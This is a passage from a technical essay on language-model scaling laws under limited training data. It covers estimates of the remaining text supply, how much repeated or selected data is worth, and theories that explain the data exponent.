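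The last row shows only a small gain from the extra text, but small changes in loss can matter a good deal. By the same formula, loss fell by 0.057 from Gopher to Chinchilla with the rounded constants and by 0.026 with the corrected ones, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. With either set of constants, the gain from the extra text is about half as large. This comparison is crude, since nobody knows whether an equal fall in loss would improve a far stronger model as much.

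The shape of the formula matters even more than the constants. Fitted to Videau and colleagues' SK-Grid runs, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a model of unlimited size would gain 0.023 from the extra text, while the Skaling formula predicts about 0.11, though both extrapolate far beyond the data.

Some experiments suggest that the Chinchilla sum understates the value of text. The sum assumes that a shortage of text adds the same amount to the loss of every model, whatever its size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and between 100 million and 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the number of passes and the regularisation for each combination. The penalty for having less text grew with model size, as it does in the Skaling formula, so it should be greatest for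 the very large models that a developer with too much compute and too little text would train. However, the experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much text as today's large training runs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

The formula also shows how long developers could keep improving models by making them larger without adding data. A model with unlimited parameters trained on D tokens has the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained on (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times as many tokens. That factor is 8.5 with the rounded constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, and training on that many tokens would take 50 to 56 times the compute of a compute-optimal model trained on D tokens. Villalobos and colleagues similarly found that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the gains level off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude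 of ordinary scaling. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 50 in less than two and a half years. Real models would gain less because their parameters are limited.

### Private text, images and video

Taken literally, claims that AI has run out of training data are wrong by a wide margin. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion. Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have already used up all human training data, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has declared that "peak data" is here. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and rejects the idea that data has run out.

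Developers can't practically use much of this text. People didn't expect their messages to be used for training, so using them would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also split among competing companies, and the average social media post is probably less useful than the average web page. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even if one developer could use all of it, this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

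Villalobos and colleagues estimate that existing images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and existing video to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a bottleneck. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Chinchilla formula supports the same conclusion. Going from 300 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens would lower the loss of a model of unlimited size by only another 0.017 with the rounded constants and 0.006 with the corrected ones. Small amounts of private data could still be valuable, for instance if they record how specialists do work that the public web hardly covers, but the benefit would barely show in a loss averaged over all text.

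Villalobos and colleagues expect some mixture of synthetic text, other kinds of data and better data efficiency to overcome a shortage of training text, partly because laboratories have so far spent far less on data than on compute and could shift their budgets. Their forecast therefore supports work on data efficiency as one of several remedies, but it doesn't show whether that is the best one.

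### Smaller training runs than outsiders assumed

Compute forecasts may start from figures that are too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the company's models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of compute and that public estimates had typically been too high. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs needs only 18 trillion tokens, half of what Alibaba already had in 2025, so a developer in that position is short of compute rather than text.

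This delays the shortage less than one might expect, because compute grows exponentially. The largest training run listed in the *Epoch AI* notes is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in two and a half years from the Grok 4 figure, or three and a half from 10²⁶ FLOPs. Overestimating the starting compute by a factor of five therefore shifts the date by one year.

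An error in the growth rate would matter more. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year and, on that trend, would last about nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is still far faster than text is growing.

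### Compute for reinforcement learning and for running models

Developers could also use their extra compute for something other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's November figures, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and ways to check the answers, but not trillions of new tokens of web text. If most future progress comes from it, a shortage of text will matter less.

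This is a strong objection to the urgency of the argument, but it doesn't remove the shortage. If pretraining compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates sales of AI computing capacity are growing, compute-optimal datasets would grow about 1.6-fold a year. They would take nearly five years to go from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, compared with less than three if compute grew fivefold a year. Better pretraining also still seems to help reasoning models. In Ivanov's sample of open-weight models, about half of the recent gain in capability came with lower pretraining loss.

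Compute used to run models, by contrast, increases the demand for text, because heavy use makes overtraining worthwhile. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on up to 100 times the usual number of tokens per parameter might be profitable, and that if frontier developers did so, a single run would have used the whole stock of text by 2025. Published datasets show no sign of that for the largest models, but a developer that expects heavy use has a reason to want more text even if its training budget stops growing.

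## How much is repeated text worth?

The estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens of public text assumes that training on text more than once can make it worth three to five times as much. The real gain depends on how quickly tokens lose value when they are repeated. Since 2023, several groups have fitted scaling laws to measure this, but those laws lead to very different recommendations for the same dataset.

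In the formulas below, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, so four epochs means R = 3. The model processes D = U(1 + R) tokens in total.

### Effective tokens

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues fitted the first scaling law for repeated data. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Some runs lasted 1,500 epochs, and the longest processed 900 billion tokens. In one series they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In another they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the new text with repeats.

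Repeating training text a few times does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, repeating the data for up to about four epochs made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks, but scores began to drop after that.

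To turn this into a formula, Muennighoff and colleagues supposed that each pass is worth a fixed share, s, of the pass before it. The whole dataset is then worth U + sU + s²U and so on. When s is close to 1, that sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

D′, the number of effective tokens, replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R\* sets how slowly repeats lose value. The fit gives R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table applies the formula to 100 billion unique tokens, with the data term calculated from the constants for C4.

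| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the last pass | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | | | 0.195 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 91% | 85% | 0.122 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 64% | 39% | 0.085 |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 24% | 2% | 0.073 |
| Unlimited | | 1.64 trillion | | | 0.073 |

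Going from 16 epochs to 64 takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.012. However long training lasts, the repeated dataset is never worth more than 16.4 times its size in new text.

The law treats oversized models the same way. The Chinchilla rule gives a matching model size for a given amount of unique text, and any parameters beyond it count for less and less. The constant for these extra parameters is 5.3, so they lose value sooner than repeated tokens do. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised developers short of text to increase the number of epochs somewhat faster than the model size. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

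### When more passes make a model worse

Under this law, extra passes over the data can stop helping but never raise the loss. Real models can overfit, memorising details of the training text so that their loss on that text keeps falling while their loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in a 44-epoch run, where the loss rose partway through training and the law badly underestimated the final loss. They excluded clearly overfitting runs when fitting the law, because its formula could not represent them, and expected suitable regularisation to prevent overfitting.

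Models often overfit when their training data is repeated many times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. Among runs that repeated data and could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass. No number of effective tokens between U and D can describe those runs.

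Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. With a single pass, R is zero and the formula becomes the Chinchilla law. A more flexible version replaces the last term with P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ. Its fitted exponents are δ = 1.68, γ = 0.64 and κ = 1.35. Because δ is greater than 1, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. The table shows this version's predictions for two models trained on 200 million unique tokens.

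| Epochs | Data term | Penalty, 250 million parameters | Loss, 250 million parameters | Penalty, 500 million parameters | Loss, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 0.013 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.033 | 3.30 | 0.083 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 | 0.343 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 | 1.229 | 4.03 |

At eight epochs the smaller model is still improving, but the larger one is already getting worse. After 16 epochs the larger model would be worse than it was after one.

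The penalty fits much better than the effective-token law. On their own multi-epoch runs, Lovelace and colleagues found that the effective-token law explained 58% of the variation in loss, while the one-constant penalty explained 95% and the four-constant penalty explained 99%. On the runs published in 2023, including many with heavy repetition, the figures were 87%, 94% and 96%.

They also trained the models that the competing laws recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the Chinchilla law recommended 390 million parameters and 8 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 18.95 (lower is better). With twice the compute, it recommended 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and perplexity rose to 20.44. The penalty law recommended 700 million parameters and 5 epochs for the smaller budget and 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs for the larger one, and perplexity fell from 18.48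 to 17.73. Beyond a certain budget, then, the penalty law recommends a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

That is the opposite of the 2023 advice, and Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to the constants behind that advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the basic Chinchilla formula to points from an earlier study, and it explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs. Refitting it to those runs raised that figure to 99%. The refit also raised the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that extra parameters hardly lose value. With the new constants, the 2023 law also favors larger models.

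This account convincingly explains the fitted advice, but not the direct test from 2023, in which the smaller model did win. That test used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. Their multi-epoch fits also cover only small runs, with at most 500 million parameters, 800 million unique tokens and 16 epochs. The penalty also depends on the training recipe, since much stronger regularisation cut the coefficient P by about 70%.

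### The compute-data law

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, returned to effective tokens but allowed the ceiling to vary. Their law also covers paraphrased text, so it speaks of derived tokens, which are any tokens a developer makes from the original dataset. Each derived token is worth η new ones, where η lies between 0 and 1:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η × derived tokens)^β.

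They call η the token effectiveness. For repetition it is

η = (R\*/R) × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

which gives the 2023 formula again if R\* is constant. Here R\* changes with the model size and the number of unique tokens per parameter:

R\* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41),

where the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R\* is about 8.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and 4.0 for one with 600 million. In the second case, unlimited repetition would make the text worth five times its size, not 16.

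The two exponents nearly cancel, leaving N with a power of only 0.01 for a fixed dataset. The ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the amount of unique text, and it falls as the dataset grows. Both exponents are uncertain enough that model size could still have a moderate effect, but the central estimate is hard to reconcile with the penalty law, in which repeating the same text harms larger models more.

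The law divides training into three regimes. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.71 after one pass. Training is then compute-bound, because more passes can lower the loss to 2.36. At that point training becomes data-bound, and only new text can lower the loss further. Unlimited new text would bring it down to 2.02, where training would be model-bound and only more parameters would help.

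Qin and colleagues fitted the law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. When they refitted it to only the two smallest sizes, it predicted the losses of the larger models with a typical error of about 8%. On a loss of 2.71, that is an error of 0.22, which is large compared with the 0.35 that repetition could gain at most in the example above, though they describe the transfer as clean. More reassuringly, benchmark performance followed loss along a single curve whether the models had trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text, so a loss reduction from repetition seems to be worth as much as the same reduction from new text.

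### A law with a floor and a ceiling

Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu take another approach in *Practical Scaling Laws*. Their formula keeps the loss between the irreducible loss E and L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L₀ is ln 32,000, or 10.37. The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small, h/(1 + h) almost equals h. If the text is also plentiful and the model reads it once, the overfitting part is negligible and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

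The law predicts the lowest loss reached during training, not the loss at the end. A developer who saves copies of the model during training can return to the best one, so extra passes over the text never raise the predicted loss. The overfitting term depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of unique text, so every dataset has a best model size, and models larger than that do worse even with unlimited compute.

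Bryant and Liu refitted several laws to five published sets of runs, leaving out roughly the tenth of each set that used the most compute, and then predicted the losses of the runs they had left out. The table gives typical errors.

| Published runs | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff law | Bounded law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 9.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
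| Gadre and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Porian and colleagues | 9.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The bounded law has the lowest error in every row, but only the Muennighoff runs include repetition. On those runs, the 95% interval for its error is 4.6% to 9.7%, which includes the older law's 8.3%. Bryant and Liu also trained small language models on children's stories for many epochs. On the most compute-intensive of those runs, the bounded law was off by 18%, compared with 8% for the Muennighoff law. So the results support the bounded law more strongly as a general formula for loss than as a guide to repetition. The comparison does not include the penalty law, which appeared in the same month.

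The formula can also account for prices. Using illustrative constants, Bryant and Liu calculated that if one unique token costs as much as 10¹⁰ FLOPs, the best plan is to train for 2.7 epochs. At a hundred times that price, the best plan is 80 epochs on a much smaller dataset.

### Advice for the same dataset

Suppose a developer has 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The number of parameters times the number of epochs must then equal about 6.7 billion. The Chinchilla, refitted Muennighoff and penalty rows below show the choices that Lovelace and colleagues trained, based on constants from their own runs. The other numerical rows are calculated from each law's published constants.

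| Law | How it counts repeats | Repeated runs behind the fit | Best parameters | Best epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | As new text | None | 700 million | 10 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published constants | Value fades towards a fixed ceiling | Up to 9 billion parameters, 500 epochs | about 280 million | about 24 |
| The same law, refitted | Value fades towards a fixed ceiling | Up to 500 million parameters, 16 epochs | 950 million | 7 |
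| Lovelace and colleagues | Full value, minus a penalty that grows with each pass | Up to 500 million parameters, 16 epochs | 2.2 billion | 3 |
| Qin and colleagues | Value fades towards a ceiling that falls as the dataset grows | Up to 600 million parameters, 64 epochs | about 370 million | about 18 |
| *Practical Scaling Laws* | Full value, with overfitting set by model size and unique text | Refitted to each set of runs | A finite best size | As many as the budget allows |

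The recommended number of epochs ranges from 3 to 24. Some of this variation comes from differences in text, tokenizers and ways of counting parameters, and some from regularisation. Qin and colleagues tuned the strength of regularisation, which would let their models tolerate more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues held it at a standard value. Of the three plans that Lovelace and colleagues trained, 2.2 billion parameters for 3 epochs had the lowest perplexity, at 17.73 against 19.34 and 20.44, but nobody has trained all the plans in the table with one recipe.

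The deeper disagreement is about how to use very large amounts of compute. Under the penalty law, a developer with enough compute should eventually return towards one epoch with an enormous model, because the penalty vanishes with a single pass. Under the bounded law, the developer should stop enlarging the model at a certain size and continue with more passes. Chai and Xiong found a third pattern, in which the loss is lowest well before the compute runs out. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes only 13% of the budget above. Within the range they tested, using the rest for more parameters or more passes would raise the loss. They did not use the kind of regularisation that Qin and colleagues tuned, and they note that stronger regularisation combined with ensembles can keep the loss falling.

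### Reading the value of a repeat from measurements

Chai and Xiong avoided some of these problems by valuing repeated text without a fitted law. For each model size, they measured the loss after a single pass over different amounts of new text. They could then look up how much new text would have given the same loss as a run on repeated text.

A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one at every training length. Later passes lost value at a rate that depended on the total number of tokens processed per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about

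2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs. That comes to four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. A model trained for far longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends can therefore make better use of repeats.

Models trained on repeated text had a higher loss than models trained on the same amount of new text, and the gap depended mainly on the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. This explains several results that had seemed to conflict. When eight models trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, because the larger models had less text per parameter. In another series, the text grew in proportion to the model, and the best number on web text stayed close to four. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same relationship gives a gap of about 0.01 bits per byte for four epochs,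 which agrees with the small gap Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

Chai and Xiong's measurements conflict with the compute-data law, in which repeats lose value as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. They found that repeats gain value instead. They suggest that a small error in a fitted law can badly distort the value it implies for a repeat, because loss changes so slowly with more text. When they inferred the value of repeats from a law fitted to their own runs, the trend disappeared. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026), a theoretical study of linear regression with supporting tests on language models, also finds that the number of nearly free epochs rises with the size of the dataset. The measured curves are the stronger evidence on the direction of the effect, though both results could be right because the studies used different regularisation.

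### Repeating only part of the text

Developers often repeat their best sources more than the rest, as DeepMind did with Wikipedia for Chinchilla. Scaling laws fitted to runs that repeat the whole dataset don't carry over directly here. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that the damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeating a moderately sized subset many times hurt more than repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny subset very many times.

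The order of repetition also matters. Chai and Xiong gave models the same tokens the same number of times, but in some runs they repeated each portion several times in a row before moving on. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than a few ordinary epochs do. Repetition also does more harm when the text is easier to predict. Of the seven sources they compared, computer code had the largest rise in loss after 16 epochs, while books had none.

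### How far the frontier lies beyond the fits

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than 50,000 times as much compute as the 25-billion-token test from 2023 and about 17 million times as much as the largest test of the penalty law. DeepSeek trained one of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, about 1,100 times the size of the largest set of unique text used for the compute-data law and 41,000 times the size of the largest set that Lovelace and colleagues repeated in their fit.

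The laws give very different estimates when extrapolated this far. If those 33 trillion tokens were all unique, the 2023 law would make them worth 123 trillion after four epochs and at most 541 trillion however often they were repeated. Extrapolated to a model with a trillion parameters, the compute-data law would put the ceiling at about 38 trillion, so repetition would add little. The measurements by Chai and Xiong fall in between. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones on average over about five epochs, the text is worth roughly three times its size. If the same average holds over ten epochs, the text is worth five or six times its size. These estimates are close to the three- to fivefold gain assumed in the forecast of the text supply, but the measurements come from models with at most 361 million parameters.

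## Can a better training method change the rate at which data helps?

Repeating a dataset can make it as useful as one several times its size, and better training methods may add to that gain. The value of these gains for very large datasets depends on which part of the scaling law they change. In the Chinchilla formula, limited text adds B/D^β to the loss, where D is the number of training tokens. A better method can lower the constant B, which shrinks this term by the same percentage at every scale, or raise the data exponent β, which makes the term fall faster as text is added.

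### A smaller constant or a larger exponent

Suppose a baseline method has the constant B₁ and an improved method has B₂, while both have the same exponent and the same floor, E. The baseline on D₁ tokens matches the improved method on D₂ tokens when

B₁/D₁^β = B₂/D₂^β.

Rearranging gives the data-efficiency multiplier:

D₁/D₂ = (B₁/B₂)^(1/β).

The multiplier depends only on the constants and the exponent, so it is the same for a million tokens as for a trillion. If β is 0.30, lowering B by 20% gives a multiplier of 1.25^(1/0.30), or 2.1. If β is 0.14, the same reduction gives 4.9, because a flatter curve requires more text for the same improvement.

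If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. Suppose the two methods perform equally well at D₀ tokens and have exponents β₁ and β₂. Setting their data terms equal gives a multiplier of (D₂/D₀)^(β₂/β₁ − 1). The table compares the two gains, using an invented baseline with an exponent of 0.30 and a data term of 1.00 at 1 billion tokens.

| Training tokens | Data term, baseline | Data term, constant 20% lower | Multiplier | Data term, exponent 0.33 | Multiplier |
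|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.800 | 2.1 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.251 | 0.201 | 2.1 | 0.219 | 1.6 |
| 10 trillion | 0.063 | 0.050 | 2.1 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.016 | 0.013 | 2.1 | 0.010 | 4.0 |

The method with the larger exponent has no advantage at 1 billion tokens, but it overtakes the method with the smaller constant at about 1.7 trillion. A researcher who tested both methods only on small datasets would pick the wrong one for a frontier model.

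Most known improvements seem to change the constant in the scaling law rather than the exponent. Hestness and colleagues saw this with architectures in 2017, and Kim and colleagues measured similar exponents for their training recipes, so they can quote a single multiplier. Theories of where the exponent comes from differ on whether improvements can change it.

### The dimension of the data

One theory is based on the geometry of the data. The inputs to a network may differ in only a limited number of independent ways, d, in which case they lie on a d-dimensional surface called the data manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) models a network as dividing this surface into cells and fitting a linear function in each. Halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells. It reduces the error within each cell by a factor of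 4 and the loss, which grows as the square of the error, by a factor of 16. Loss is therefore proportional to the number of cells raised to the power −4/d.

In this theory the number of parameters sets the number of cells. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the argument to data. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again gives an exponent of about 4/d.

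Both groups tested the prediction by training "student" networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with a chosen number of inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match on real images was less clear. The Kaplan exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This doesn't refute them, because they regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, but a limit of 0.044 or less does little to predict a measured value of 0.076. Subtracting a floor from the loss would widen the gap, since the corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, implies only 11 or 12 dimensions.

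If the geometric theory is right, a method can raise the exponent by finding a representation of the data with fewer dimensions. Bahri and colleagues suggest searching for architectures that do this. In their experiments, networks that learned their own features scaled noticeably better than networks with random features, and wider networks had larger data exponents up to a point. Adding noise to the images also changed the exponent strongly, but merging the categories the network had to predict did not.

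### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the kth most common skill is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+z)). Once a model has learned n skills, the loss from all the remaining ones is proportional to n^(−z). If learning a skill takes τ examples, the rarest skill the model can learn from D tokens is the one that appears about τ times, so n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+z)). Combining the two steps gives

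L − E ∝ (D/τ)^(−z/(1+z)).

They first tested this on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with z = 0.4. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, at roughly the predicted rates. For language, they grouped tokens that a small model seemed to predict by the same internal mechanism. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, against an expected −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the test is weak.

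A clearer problem with the theory is that it predicts a smaller exponent for data, z/(1+z), than for parameters, z. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.348, which would imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

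A method that halves τ, the number of examples needed per skill, has a data-efficiency multiplier of exactly 2 at every scale. To raise the exponent, a method would have to help more with rare skills than with common ones, for instance by building the rare ones out of skills the model already has. The theory leaves out this kind of building because it treats skills as independent, although Michaud and colleagues think a hierarchy of skills may be more realistic.

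*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) provides evidence for part of this picture at a much larger scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Most of the improvement on a token came in one fairly short stretch of training, and the distribution of these learning times was enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. But Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improve at several model sizes, so it is still unclear how discrete the learning is.

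### The statistics of language

A third theory derives the exponent from measurable properties of text. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg used measurements of English that Claude Shannon had published in 1951 to propose that text becomes more predictable with longer context according to a power law. Let Hₙ be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach using the previous n tokens. In one modern form of the hypothesis, Hₙ − H∞ shrinks as n^(−γ), where H∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited context.

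Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, combined this with a second regularity: the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about D^(−1/2). Setting n^(−c) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest context a model can learn to use, which grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that range, its loss is close to the entropy at that context length:

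L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2c)).

| Text | γ | c | Predicted data exponent | Extra text needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (machine-written children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 140 times |

On Wikipedia text, then, ten times the data lets a model use 3.4 times as much context and removes 28% of the reducible loss.

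Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on both datasets, and the loss curves were consistent with the predicted exponents over most of the range they tested. The predictions used no parameters fitted to those curves. The researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every long context is impossible, but several architectures gave matching values. This is the best quantitative test of the three theories on language, but it covers useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000.

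On this account, the text determines the exponent for a broad class of deep networks, and better methods within that class change only the constant. Shallow networks probably do worse. Another class might have larger exponents. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position, improve faster with more data than Transformers do, but nobody has shown this for natural language.

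The predicted exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 are well below the Chinchilla values of 0.28 to 0.37. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes an explanation for the gap. In this account, the data's statistics determine the exponent early in training. Later the model's predictions become confident, and the softmax function, which converts the network's scores into probabilities, makes the training signal fade in a way that always produces an exponent of about 1/3. Fits to four models from Pythia, a public set trained on the same text, gave training-time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37.

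Under this theory, too, ordinary methods can improve only the constant. But it attributes the slow progress to the number of training steps rather than the amount of unique text, so reusing a large and varied enough dataset might work nearly as well as adding to it. The overfitting measured by Lovelace and colleagues and by Chai and Xiong is evidence against this for small datasets.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) complicates all the accounts that start from power laws in the data. The paper reports scaling laws even for Transformers trained on random walks through random networks, where the correlations follow no power law. But the exponents shifted steadily when Transformers were trained on progressively simpler versions of language, so the data does seem to matter. Mathematical proofs can't yet settle the question because the rigorous theory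 does not cover Transformers, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes.

### Experiments with training methods

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested this question directly on machine translation. Changing the architecture, filtering the training text or adding noise to it barely affected the data exponent. The only large change in the study came from replacing human translations with machine-made ones, which made the exponent significantly worse.

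The evidence on optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, is mixed. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper data curve for Muon, a recent optimiser, than for plain gradient descent, in models with about 100 million parameters. Few developers train language models with plain gradient descent, so a comparison with AdamW, the usual choice, is more relevant. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted a data exponent of 0.280 for AdamW and 0.207 for Muon. Those fits predict that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only by about 0.002 in loss, which is smaller than the typical error of either fit.

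*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other results that conflict in the same way. In one, Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute at frontier scale. In another, its advantage had shrunk to a factor of 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

### Choosing examples to beat a power law

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) examines whether choosing which examples to train on can make error fall faster as data grows. Its theory uses a perceptron, a simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With random examples, the perceptron's error falls as 1/D, because most new examples lie far from the boundary and add almost no information. Examples close to the boundary are harder and more informative.

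Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples lowers the error, but as the pool grows, the exponent ends up the same as it would be without selection. Reducing that share as the pool grows works better because each example kept continues to add useful information, and the error falls at least exponentially. When the pool is small, it is better to keep the easy examples.

The exponential gain requires an accurate ranking of examples. In the theory, the ranking comes from a partly trained network. If that network's boundary is 10 degrees from the correct one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and error again falls only as a power law. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

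Sorscher and colleagues confirmed the main predictions on three image datasets, where error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. On ImageNet, the largest, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best rankings. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that when methods that score examples one by one keep 30% or less of the data, they cannot beat the power law and most do worse than random selection.

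These curves plot error against the number of examples kept, but choosing those examples requires a larger pool to select from. Selecting data this way therefore saves compute for developers who have more text than they can train on, but helps much less if they have already collected all the text there is.

For language, researchers have mostly measured selection with ordinary scaling laws. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained with and without selection, with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained over 500 models on 11 datasets, most of which differed in how researchers selected the text, and expressed the gains as compute multipliers. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens a model was about to learn, and the loss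 fell 11% faster, which is useful but far from exponential improvement. Filtering web text also helps, though mainly by removing bad text.

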